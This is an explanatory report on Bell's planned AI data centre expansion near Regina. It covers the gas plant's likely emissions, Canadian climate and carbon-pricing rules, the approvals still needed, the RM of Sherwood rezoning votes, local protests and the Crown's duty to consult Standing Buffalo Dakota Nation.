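A combined-cycle gas plant emits about 0.35 tonnes per MWh, a simple-cycle gas plant about 0.5, and a Saskatchewan coal plant without carbon capture about 1.1. SaskPower's mix of 48% gas and 24% coal works out to roughly 0.48 tonnes per MWh. The table gives emissions in millions of tonnes a year.

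| Source of power | At full load | At 80% load |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion, combined-cycle gas | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Expansion, simple-cycle gas | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Phase one, SaskPower's average mix | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Phase one, entirely from coal | 2.9 | 2.3 |

At 80% load, the full campus would cause between 3.2 and 5.5 million tonnes of emissions a year, equivalent to 4% to 7% of Saskatchewan's total greenhouse gas emissions of about 75 million tonnes. Producing and transporting the natural gas would add more. Each 1% of the gas that leaked on its way to a combined-cycle plant would add the equivalent of about 200,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, based on warming over a century.

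Phase one could cause as much carbon dioxide as an efficient gas plant would emit powering an expansion three times the size of phase one. Its actual emissions depend on what SaskPower would have done without Bell. If two old coal units keep running because of the campus, the coal figure is closer. If they would have run anyway and SaskPower burns more gas to meet the extra demand, emissions would be nearer 1 million tonnes or a little less. Saskatchewan is on course to be Canada's last coal-dependent province, according to *Coal Extension Will Cost Saskatchewan 2x as Much as Renewables* (Crouch, 2026), so coal is unlikely to disappear from its power supply soon.

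The Pembina Institute, a clean energy think tank, compares the 900-megawatt gas plant with Saskatchewan's largest power plant, the 582-megawatt Poplar River coal station. The gas plant would have about one and a half times the capacity, but with a combined-cycle design it would emit about half as much as Poplar River if both ran at full power. The institute's stronger argument is that Saskatchewan has some of the country's best wind and sunshine, and that developers in Texas and Minnesota are pairing data centres with clean power. About 600 megawatts of wind turbines could supply a third of the expansion's electricity and avoid roughly 700,000 tonnes of emissions a year, with gas plants running on calm days. Bell mentions only gas in its published plan for the expansion.

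### Which climate rules would apply?

Canada's Clean Electricity Regulations, which the federal government finalized in December 2024, don't ban new gas plants. They limit a plant's yearly emissions from 2035, and they apply to units of at least 25 megawatts that connect to a regulated grid. Regina blogger John Klein (2026) cites these regulations in *Regina’s Bell AI Data Centre 4 Times Larger than Reported* because he doubts that the project's gas plant is legal.

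The basic limit is 65 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year for each gigawatt-hour a plant could generate by running at full power all year. A 900-megawatt plant could therefore emit about 510,000 tonnes a year, or around 800,000 if its owner bought the maximum amount of offsets. A combined-cycle plant of that size running at 80% load would emit 2.2 million tonnes, so it would have to capture most of its carbon dioxide or run far less often. If the plant followed a schedule like Greenlight's, it might have only three or four years before the limit took effect. A plant with no grid connection could be exempt from the rules, which gives Bell's partner a reason not to connect, even though a connection would help with backup power.

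The regulations seem unlikely to take effect in Saskatchewan as written. The provincial government rejects them, and Ottawa agreed in November 2025 to suspend them in Alberta while it negotiated carbon pricing with that province. An older federal regulation, from 2018, limits carbon dioxide emissions from new gas turbines that mainly supply the grid. The limit is 420 tonnes per gigawatt-hour for turbines above 150 megawatts and 550 for smaller ones. A large simple-cycle turbine would exceed its limit and a small one would meet it, but the regulation might not cover a plant that served only Bell.

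Carbon pricing is just as unsettled. Saskatchewan stopped charging its industrial carbon price in April 2025, and Harrison says it won't return, but SaskPower was still recording carbon costs in spring 2026. Alberta has more certainty. Carney and Alberta's premier, Danielle Smith, agreed in May to bring the province's effective price to $130 a tonne by 2040, according to The Canadian Press' *Alberta energy deal does little to reduce Canada’s emissions* (2026).

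The amount at stake is large. Industrial systems usually charge only for emissions above a free allowance:

carbon cost = (emissions − free allowance) × price per tonne

The federal schedule set a headline carbon price of $110 a tonne for 2026. At that price, the owner of a combined-cycle plant emitting 2.2 million tonnes a year would pay about $240 million annually if none of its emissions were exempt, more than twice what its gas would cost at the wellhead. If 90% were exempt, the owner would pay about $24 million. Whoever finances the plant will want to know which amount to expect, and will probably want Bell's tenants to bear the risk.

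### Pollution closer to the ground

Burning gas also produces nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. The choice of equipment affects these emissions much more than it affects carbon dioxide emissions. A modern plant that treats its exhaust with ammonia and a catalyst might emit 0.05 kilograms per MWh, and a simple-cycle plant without this treatment perhaps 0.4. At 80% load, the expansion would produce about 300 to 2,500 tonnes a year. Older coal units commonly emit more than a kilogram per MWh, along with sulphur dioxide and mercury, but SaskPower's coal units are a long way from Regina.

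The municipality's summary says phase one must have all provincial air quality permits in place before the site operates. McKell said Bell has measured existing air quality nearby. The catalyst is the most useful thing a provincial permit could require for the large gas plant, because the technology is well established and the plant could run day and night for decades.

### Could anyone use the waste heat?

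At 80% load, phase one would give off about 7.6 million gigajoules of heat a year, as much energy as 75,000 Saskatchewan houses get from gas. But most of it would be lukewarm, so heating ordinary buildings with it would usually require heat pumps as well as insulated pipes. The campus would also produce heat in July, when few buildings need heating.

A greenhouse is a sensible customer for the heat because it can use water at a fairly low temperature. Baxtel describes the University of Regina greenhouse only as "possible", and lists heat reuse among the subjects of Bell's partnership with George Gordon First Nation. Bell's "advanced discussions" in March about piping heat to its neighbours have not led to an announced contract. Neither the development conditions nor the tenants' leases are known to depend on one.

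Even a successful greenhouse project would use little of the data centre's heat. If greenhouses filled the entire 35-acre parcel next door, they might need 35 megawatts on the coldest nights, about an eighth of what phase one can supply. Using this heat instead of burning gas would avoid roughly 20,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or about 2% of the emissions from generating phase one's electricity with SaskPower's average mix of power sources.

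## Who must approve the expansion, and who opposes it?

The Saskatchewan government controls most of the approvals Bell still needs, and it has already endorsed the expansion. The Rural Municipality of Sherwood rezoned the land on 5 November 2026, four days before an election for five of its council seats. Residents, the provincial opposition, Regina's city council and a First Nation have all asked for more information or more time. None of them has a veto, although a court could cancel a provincial approval if the government failed in its duty to consult First Nations.

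### What Bell needs

| Approval | Who decides | What it could stop or change | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rezoning of 895 acres | RM of Sherwood | Any industrial use of the land | Passed on 5 November |
| Purchase of the farmland | Farm Land Security Board | Bell's ownership of the land | A condition of the purchase agreements |
| Environmental assessment | Provincial environment minister | The whole expansion, or its design | Expected before construction |
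| Private power supply | SaskPower | The gas plant's right to supply the campus | Probably needed, whoever owns the plant |
| Federal impact assessment | Federal agency and minister | The gas plant | Depends on the plant's size and effects |
| Zoning for the gas plant | The municipality that hosts it | The plant's location | Bell has not disclosed the site |
| Development agreement and building permits | RM of Sherwood | Noise, drainage, wells and building design | Separate from phase one's agreement |

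The environmental assessment could change the project the most. Under Saskatchewan's Environmental Assessment Act, a company needs the environment minister's approval for any project that counts as a "development". The minister can approve the project, with or without conditions, or refuse it. The Act sets out six tests, and a project that meets any one of them is a development. The expansion fits two of them fairly well. One covers projects that are likely to have a significant impact on the environment, or that require another project that is likely to. The expansion seems to meet this test because its nine data centre buildings can't run without a 900-megawatt gas plant. The other covers projects that cause widespread public concern about environmental changes, so the protests could matter legally even though they haven't changed any votes.

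The province could still decide that the data centre buildings don't need a full assessment. Blake reported after the November vote that a provincial assessment was expected, but Bell committed only to "any applicable" ones in its September release. Phase one didn't have a full assessment. Dan Rink of Bell AI Fabric told the council in April that the project had not triggered the formal process, which the NDP had been questioning.

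A full assessment would make construction in 2027 difficult. The company would have to study the site, write an impact statement and wait while the province and the public review it. Studies of birds and plants usually take at least one spring and summer.

The province would also have to decide whether to assess the buildings and the gas plant together. If Bell applied for the buildings and its power partner applied separately for the plant, each application would describe only part of the effects. A single assessment would be better, because the plant would cause most of the emissions and would be built only to run the buildings.

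Federal review would mainly concern the gas plant. Ottawa's 2019 project list under the Impact Assessment Act includes new fossil-fuel power plants of 200 megawatts or more, as well as expansions that raise a plant's capacity by at least half, to a total of 200 megawatts or more. Starting with a smaller plant and expanding it to that size would therefore only postpone the question of review. The Impact Assessment Agency of Canada first decides whether a listed project needs a full federal assessment. Since Parliament amended the Act in 2024, the review has focused on federal matters such as fish, migratory birds and effects on Indigenous peoples. The plant's carbon dioxide emissions alone probably wouldn't be grounds for refusing it.

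The farmland board's approval may not be a formality. Saskatchewan restricts farmland ownership by companies that aren't fully Canadian-owned. BCE has foreign shareholders, which is probably why the purchases need the board's consent.

The development agreement is Sherwood's best remaining chance to change the expansion. The municipality used the phase one agreement to impose its 16 conditions. For the expansion, it could set a noise limit at the property line, ask for a larger security deposit or limit how much cropland Bell strips at one time. Its bargaining power will shrink once Bell has a tenant waiting and a crew on site.

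### How phase one got through

The first approval sought for phase one was rezoning. A numbered company, 102226744 Saskatchewan Ltd., asked the municipality to rezone 160 acres, and the request was in the documents for a special council meeting on 9 February, five weeks before Bell and the province announced the data centre. Letters from the University of Regina and Saskatchewan Polytechnic confirmed that the company was Bell, according to 620 CKRM. The City of Regina had a formal role at that stage and waived a requirement for a more detailed plan of the area.

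Global News' *Bell’s AI data centre approved by council amidst chaotic protest* reports that Bell got its rezoning in 21 days and its development agreement in another 19. Andrew Sancton, who studies municipal politics at the University of Western Ontario, could not recall anything remotely similar being approved that quickly. Rink replied that rural areas can often build fast, and that a Bell facility in Merritt, British Columbia, had moved at the same speed. But Merritt is a weak precedent because it is a 13-megawatt site, less than a twentieth the size of phase one.

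Four council members resigned in March, leaving too few to hold a valid meeting. About a week before the vote on the development agreement, the provincial government appointed an interim reeve (the head of a rural council) and three councillors, CJME reported. The reeve was Ray Orb, a former president of the province's association of rural municipalities. If the agreement took 19 days, Bell applied for it around 1 April, and the four appointees joined partway through the process.

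The council unanimously approved the agreement on 20 April. Grasslands News' *RM of Sherwood approves AI data centre* (2026) includes a photograph of protesters at the provincial legislature two days earlier. The council meeting took less than an hour. Security guards kept most of the public out because the room was small, and the online stream had no sound for at least part of the discussion. Estimates of the crowd outside range from 60 people to more than 100. Two registered delegates asked to speak before the vote, but the council refused because they hadn't submitted formal requests.

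Unlike the crowd, the seven families next to the site weren't opposing the data centre by the time of the vote. A week earlier, they had complained to the council that their concerns had been "deferred, reduced, or ignored" at every stage, Global News reported. McKell, their spokesperson, said that they had submitted 42 questions, that Bell and the municipality had addressed 20, and that the families had withdrawn another 20. Rink accepted their last two requests, on wells and low-frequency noise. As the families left, some protesters accused them of taking money, which McKell called "absolutely ridiculous".

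Orb took the seven families' agreement as a good reason to go ahead. It was a good reason on questions like wells and noise, but the families could not speak for everyone in the region on power bills, emissions or First Nations' rights. The public had the least chance to comment on those subjects.

### The vote of 5 November

The municipality released Bell's expansion application at a special meeting on 7 October, and the public hearing followed on 5 November. Residents and First Nations representatives raised concerns at the hearing about consultation and the environment, and protesters gathered outside, according to Blake.

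The council then unanimously passed two bylaws that rezoned about 895 acres from agricultural to light industrial use and amended the municipality's official community plan, its long-term guide to land use. Councillor Kevin Chekay did not take part because he owns some of the land that Bell wants to buy. Saskatchewan's minister responsible for municipalities normally has to approve bylaws like these before they take effect.

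That minister, Eric Schmalz, defended the vote in the legislature the same day. The four appointees still held a majority on the council, and their terms were about to end. Erika Ritchie, the NDP's government relations critic, said they were making very significant decisions without letting the council elected the following Monday do its own due diligence (Cairns, 2026, *NDP questions timing of rezoning vote for Bell AI data centre*). Schmalz replied that councils sometimes lose their quorum and the government then has to appoint "caretakers" to carry on their business. He pointed out that Harry Van Mulligen, a minister in the last NDP government, had done the same in Sherwood in 2007.

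Schmalz is right that the appointments were legal and had a precedent. Without them, Sherwood could not have issued permits or paid its bills. But his own word, "caretakers", supports Ritchie's argument about timing. A caretaker council has good reason to handle routine business, but much less reason to rezone 895 acres in its last week. Bell had not announced a tenant, and its application gave 2027 as the earliest year for construction. Leaving the vote to the next council would probably have delayed Bell by a few weeks, or perhaps a couple of months if the new members wanted another hearing.

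The result might have been the same anyway. The vote was unanimous, so any elected councillors who took part also supported the bylaws.

### The new council

Opponents could have run for the council, but few people did. Nominations closed in early October, about three weeks after Bell announced the expansion. Three of the five open seats, including the reeve's, had only one candidate (Cairns, 2026, *Three acclamations, two contested seats in RM of Sherwood elections*). Carl Husum replaced Orb as reeve without a vote, and Christopher Reynolds and Jeff Poissant also won their seats unopposed.

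| Seat | Candidates |
|---|---|
| Reeve | Carl Husum (unopposed) |
| Division 2 | Parker Schikowski, Draedon Hozempa, Dan Hebert |
| Division 3 | John Wilke, Harry Frank |
| Division 4 | Christopher Reynolds (unopposed) |
| Division 6 | Jeff Poissant (unopposed) |

In *Saskatchewan’s Not Losing Democracy. We’re Just Now Used to Living Without It*, Robert (2026) reports that about 100 people voted in Sherwood's two contested divisions and questions whether the province needs hundreds of such small municipalities. That is a fair question when Sherwood has to decide on the zoning for a $50 billion project. Most people who live near the campus live in Regina and couldn't vote in Sherwood.

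The new members could in principle reopen the rezoning, because a council can usually change a zoning bylaw by passing another after a public hearing. That would be much harder once Bell had bought the land and obtained permits. The new council is more likely to influence the project through the development agreement, where it can ask for better terms without opposing the expansion outright.

### What opponents want

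The protests resumed soon after the September announcement. On 23 September, people marched noisily around Sherwood's municipal office while the council met. The council let them in to express their concerns, and its members eventually packed up and left (Olecko, 2026, *Protesters disrupt RM of Sherwood meeting over Bell AI data centre expansion*).

The protesters objected for different reasons. Sally Mahood, a retired family doctor, accepts AI in medicine but said data centres this large were "about profit seeking". Taran Ulrich was frustrated that the process had not been democratic. Koby Schwab, who helped organize the April protest, had told CJME that the issue was "up-versus-down" more than left or right. Others worry about water, emissions or their power bills. A better cooling system or a lower power rate might satisfy some of these people, but not those who think the campus shouldn't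 exist.

The NDP wants a moratorium on very large data centres, which would go further than its earlier demand for consultation before construction. A moratorium would affect more than Bell, because over 30 other data centre applications were waiting in August. On the day of the September protest, the party's Brittney Senger called on the government to reveal where those projects would go. The government has responded by setting rules for data centres and continuing to accept proposals.

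A short moratorium could be useful if the province spent the time publishing its terms for private power plants and deciding how to assess them, though tenants who need computing capacity quickly might sign leases elsewhere. The NDP can't impose one while in opposition. The Saskatchewan Party won a majority in 2024, and the next election is due in 2028, by which time Bell could have several new buildings under way. One protester, Wendy Wiest, was disappointed that the NDP didn't attend the September protest, and told Olecko that the party should act like a leader if it wanted to win the next election.

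Regina city councillor Sarah Turnbull proposed in September that city staff report on how the expansion would affect the city (Olecko, 2026, *Regina councillor raises concerns about Bell’s data centre expansion*). Bell soon offered to answer questions, Turnbull said in an interview (Smith, 2026, *Regina council expecting updates from Bell on expanded AI data centre*). On 14 October, the council heard from residents, industry representatives and Bell executives for nearly seven and a half hours, then voted 5–4 to seek more information.

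Much of that debate was about what Regina could do about a project outside its limits, according to *Regina council backs closer scrutiny of Bell AI data centre expansion* (Conroy, 2026). The city has little power to affect it. A city can often influence development just beyond its boundary because the developer needs its water and sewers, but the plans for phase one include private cisterns and a septic system, so Bell doesn't depend on Regina for either. The city gave up its clearest formal role in phase one when it waived the detailed plan in February, before it knew that the campus might quadruple in size.

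The 5–4 vote could still be useful, because city staff can estimate how many workers will need housing and how construction traffic will affect Regina's roads, then submit their findings to the provincial assessment. Taya Triffo, an organizer who spoke at the meeting, described the aim as "just trying to get some basic questions answered".

### The case for going ahead

Supporters, including a tradespeople's group, emphasize the economic benefits most. Mirko Bibic said on BCE's earnings call on 5 November, hours before the Sherwood vote was reported, that the project had brought more than 1,100 workers to the site, according to Hudes. That is more than double the number working there on 1 October. Bell may have hired quickly to fit out the first hall, or Bibic may have counted everyone who has worked on the project so far. Either way, many people in and around Regina already have paid work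 on phase one, while the harms that opponents fear are mostly still to come and may turn out smaller than expected.

The provincial government presents the campus as national infrastructure that would keep Canadian data under Canadian control. Orb called it "a success story for the province" and said people probably already use AI, especially in farming, health care and municipal work.

Rink and Orb also defend the speed of the approvals. Rink said that Bell chose Saskatchewan partly because it "still knows how to get things done quickly". Speed is valuable to a landlord whose tenants are competing for computing capacity, and a slow approval doesn't necessarily produce better conditions. For example, the neighbours of phase one got well monitoring and a noise test within a few weeks. But this argument is weaker for the expansion, which is less urgent because its gas plant could take four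 years or more to build.

Bibic acknowledged "concerns that are arising in some segments" but said that people in and around Regina and Sherwood were "very supportive actually". He didn't cite a poll in the remarks Hudes reported. The size of the protests doesn't measure public opinion either. A hundred people are a tiny fraction of the roughly 250,000 who live in the Regina area, but most people with an opinion about a project never go to a protest or a council meeting. A random survey of 400 residents would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Bell could easily afford one, and the results would be more informative if the questions mentioned the gas plant as well as the jobs.

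Bibic also cited the support of George Gordon First Nation, but Janna Pratt, a member of the First Nation, told CJME in April that the community had not been properly consulted and that its land code requires consultation on land use. Such codes normally govern a First Nation's own reserve land, so this one may apply to developments that George Gordon plans with Bell rather than to Bell's site.

### Standing Buffalo and the duty to consult

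Standing Buffalo Dakota Nation, about 75 kilometres northeast of Regina, has made the most specific request of any opponent. In October, Chief Rodger Redman wrote to Bell that the campus was on the First Nation's unceded traditional territory, and asked for the technical reports and approval records so the First Nation could do its own review. Bell replied with information on water, cooling and power, and invited Redman to meet. It also said it had already carried out the consultations the province had asked for. Redman says the details are still incomplete.

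Bell's reply raises the question of who was supposed to consult whom. Canada's constitution protects Aboriginal and treaty rights. In *Haida Nation v. British Columbia* (2004), the Supreme Court of Canada held that governments have to consult before making decisions that could harm those rights, even if a First Nation hasn't yet proved its claim in court. The duty arises when:

- the Crown, meaning the federal or provincial government, knows or should know about a right or a credible claim to one
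- the Crown is considering a decision or action
- that decision could harm the right

How much consultation the Crown owes depends on the strength of the claim and the seriousness of the possible harm. When the claim is weak and the possible harm is minor, the Crown may only have to give notice, share information and discuss any concerns. When the claim is strong and the possible harm is serious, it may have to change the project, but the duty doesn't give a First Nation a veto.

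Companies don't owe the duty to consult. A government can ask a company to do some of the consultation, as Saskatchewan seems to have done with Bell, but the government remains responsible for whether it was good enough. Municipalities probably don't owe the duty either. British Columbia's Court of Appeal reached that conclusion in 2012 in a case about the city of Salmon Arm, though the ruling doesn't bind Saskatchewan's courts. The November rezoning was therefore probably not the decision that triggered the duty.

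Provincial decisions, including some by Crown corporations, are different. In *Rio Tinto Alcan v. Carrier Sekani Tribal Council* (2010), the Supreme Court accepted that BC Hydro, British Columbia's public power company, was acting for the Crown when it agreed to buy electricity. It found no duty to consult because the purchase would cause no new harm to the First Nations' rights. If a new gas plant needed SaskPower's permission to supply the campus, it would be harder to argue that SaskPower's approval changed nothing.

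Standing Buffalo's claim is unusual for southern Saskatchewan because the nation never signed a treaty giving up land. Regina is in the territory of Treaty 4, which the Crown made with Cree, Saulteaux and other nations in 1874, and George Gordon is a Treaty 4 First Nation. Ottawa treated the Dakota as refugees from the United States for generations, and apologized for this in 2024. In its 2010 consultation policy, Saskatchewan rejected claims that Aboriginal title (ownership of ancestral land) still exists anywhere in the province. Standing Buffalo and the province therefore disagree about the strength of the claim itself, regardless of the data centre.

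Harm to hunting or gathering on the site is likely to be small because the land has long been private cropland. Water is a better reason for concern because phase one's stormwater ponds release water towards Wascana Creek, which flows into the Qu'Appelle River upstream of Standing Buffalo's reserve. A serious spill could therefore affect the First Nation, though it would be heavily diluted by the time it reached the reserve. The gas plant could have larger effects, depending on where Bell's partner builds it.

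It is unclear whether the Crown met its duty to consult for phase one. Bell says it did what the province asked, but that doesn't show whether the province asked for enough. Even the lowest level of consultation includes sharing information, so Redman's request for documents is reasonable even if the title claim turns out to be weak. Bell may have good reasons to withhold commercial details, but they wouldn't apply to groundwater tests.

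The province can still easily consult properly on the expansion, because consultation has to happen before the decision and the environmental assessment would be a natural place for it. The Trans Mountain oil pipeline shows the risk of consulting badly. In 2018 the Federal Court of Appeal cancelled the pipeline's approval, partly because federal officials had mostly taken notes of First Nations' concerns without responding to them. The federal government consulted again and approved the project about ten months later. A similar ruling at Sherwood would probably delay the expansion without ending it, but a tenant with a deadline for getting its computers running might not wait.
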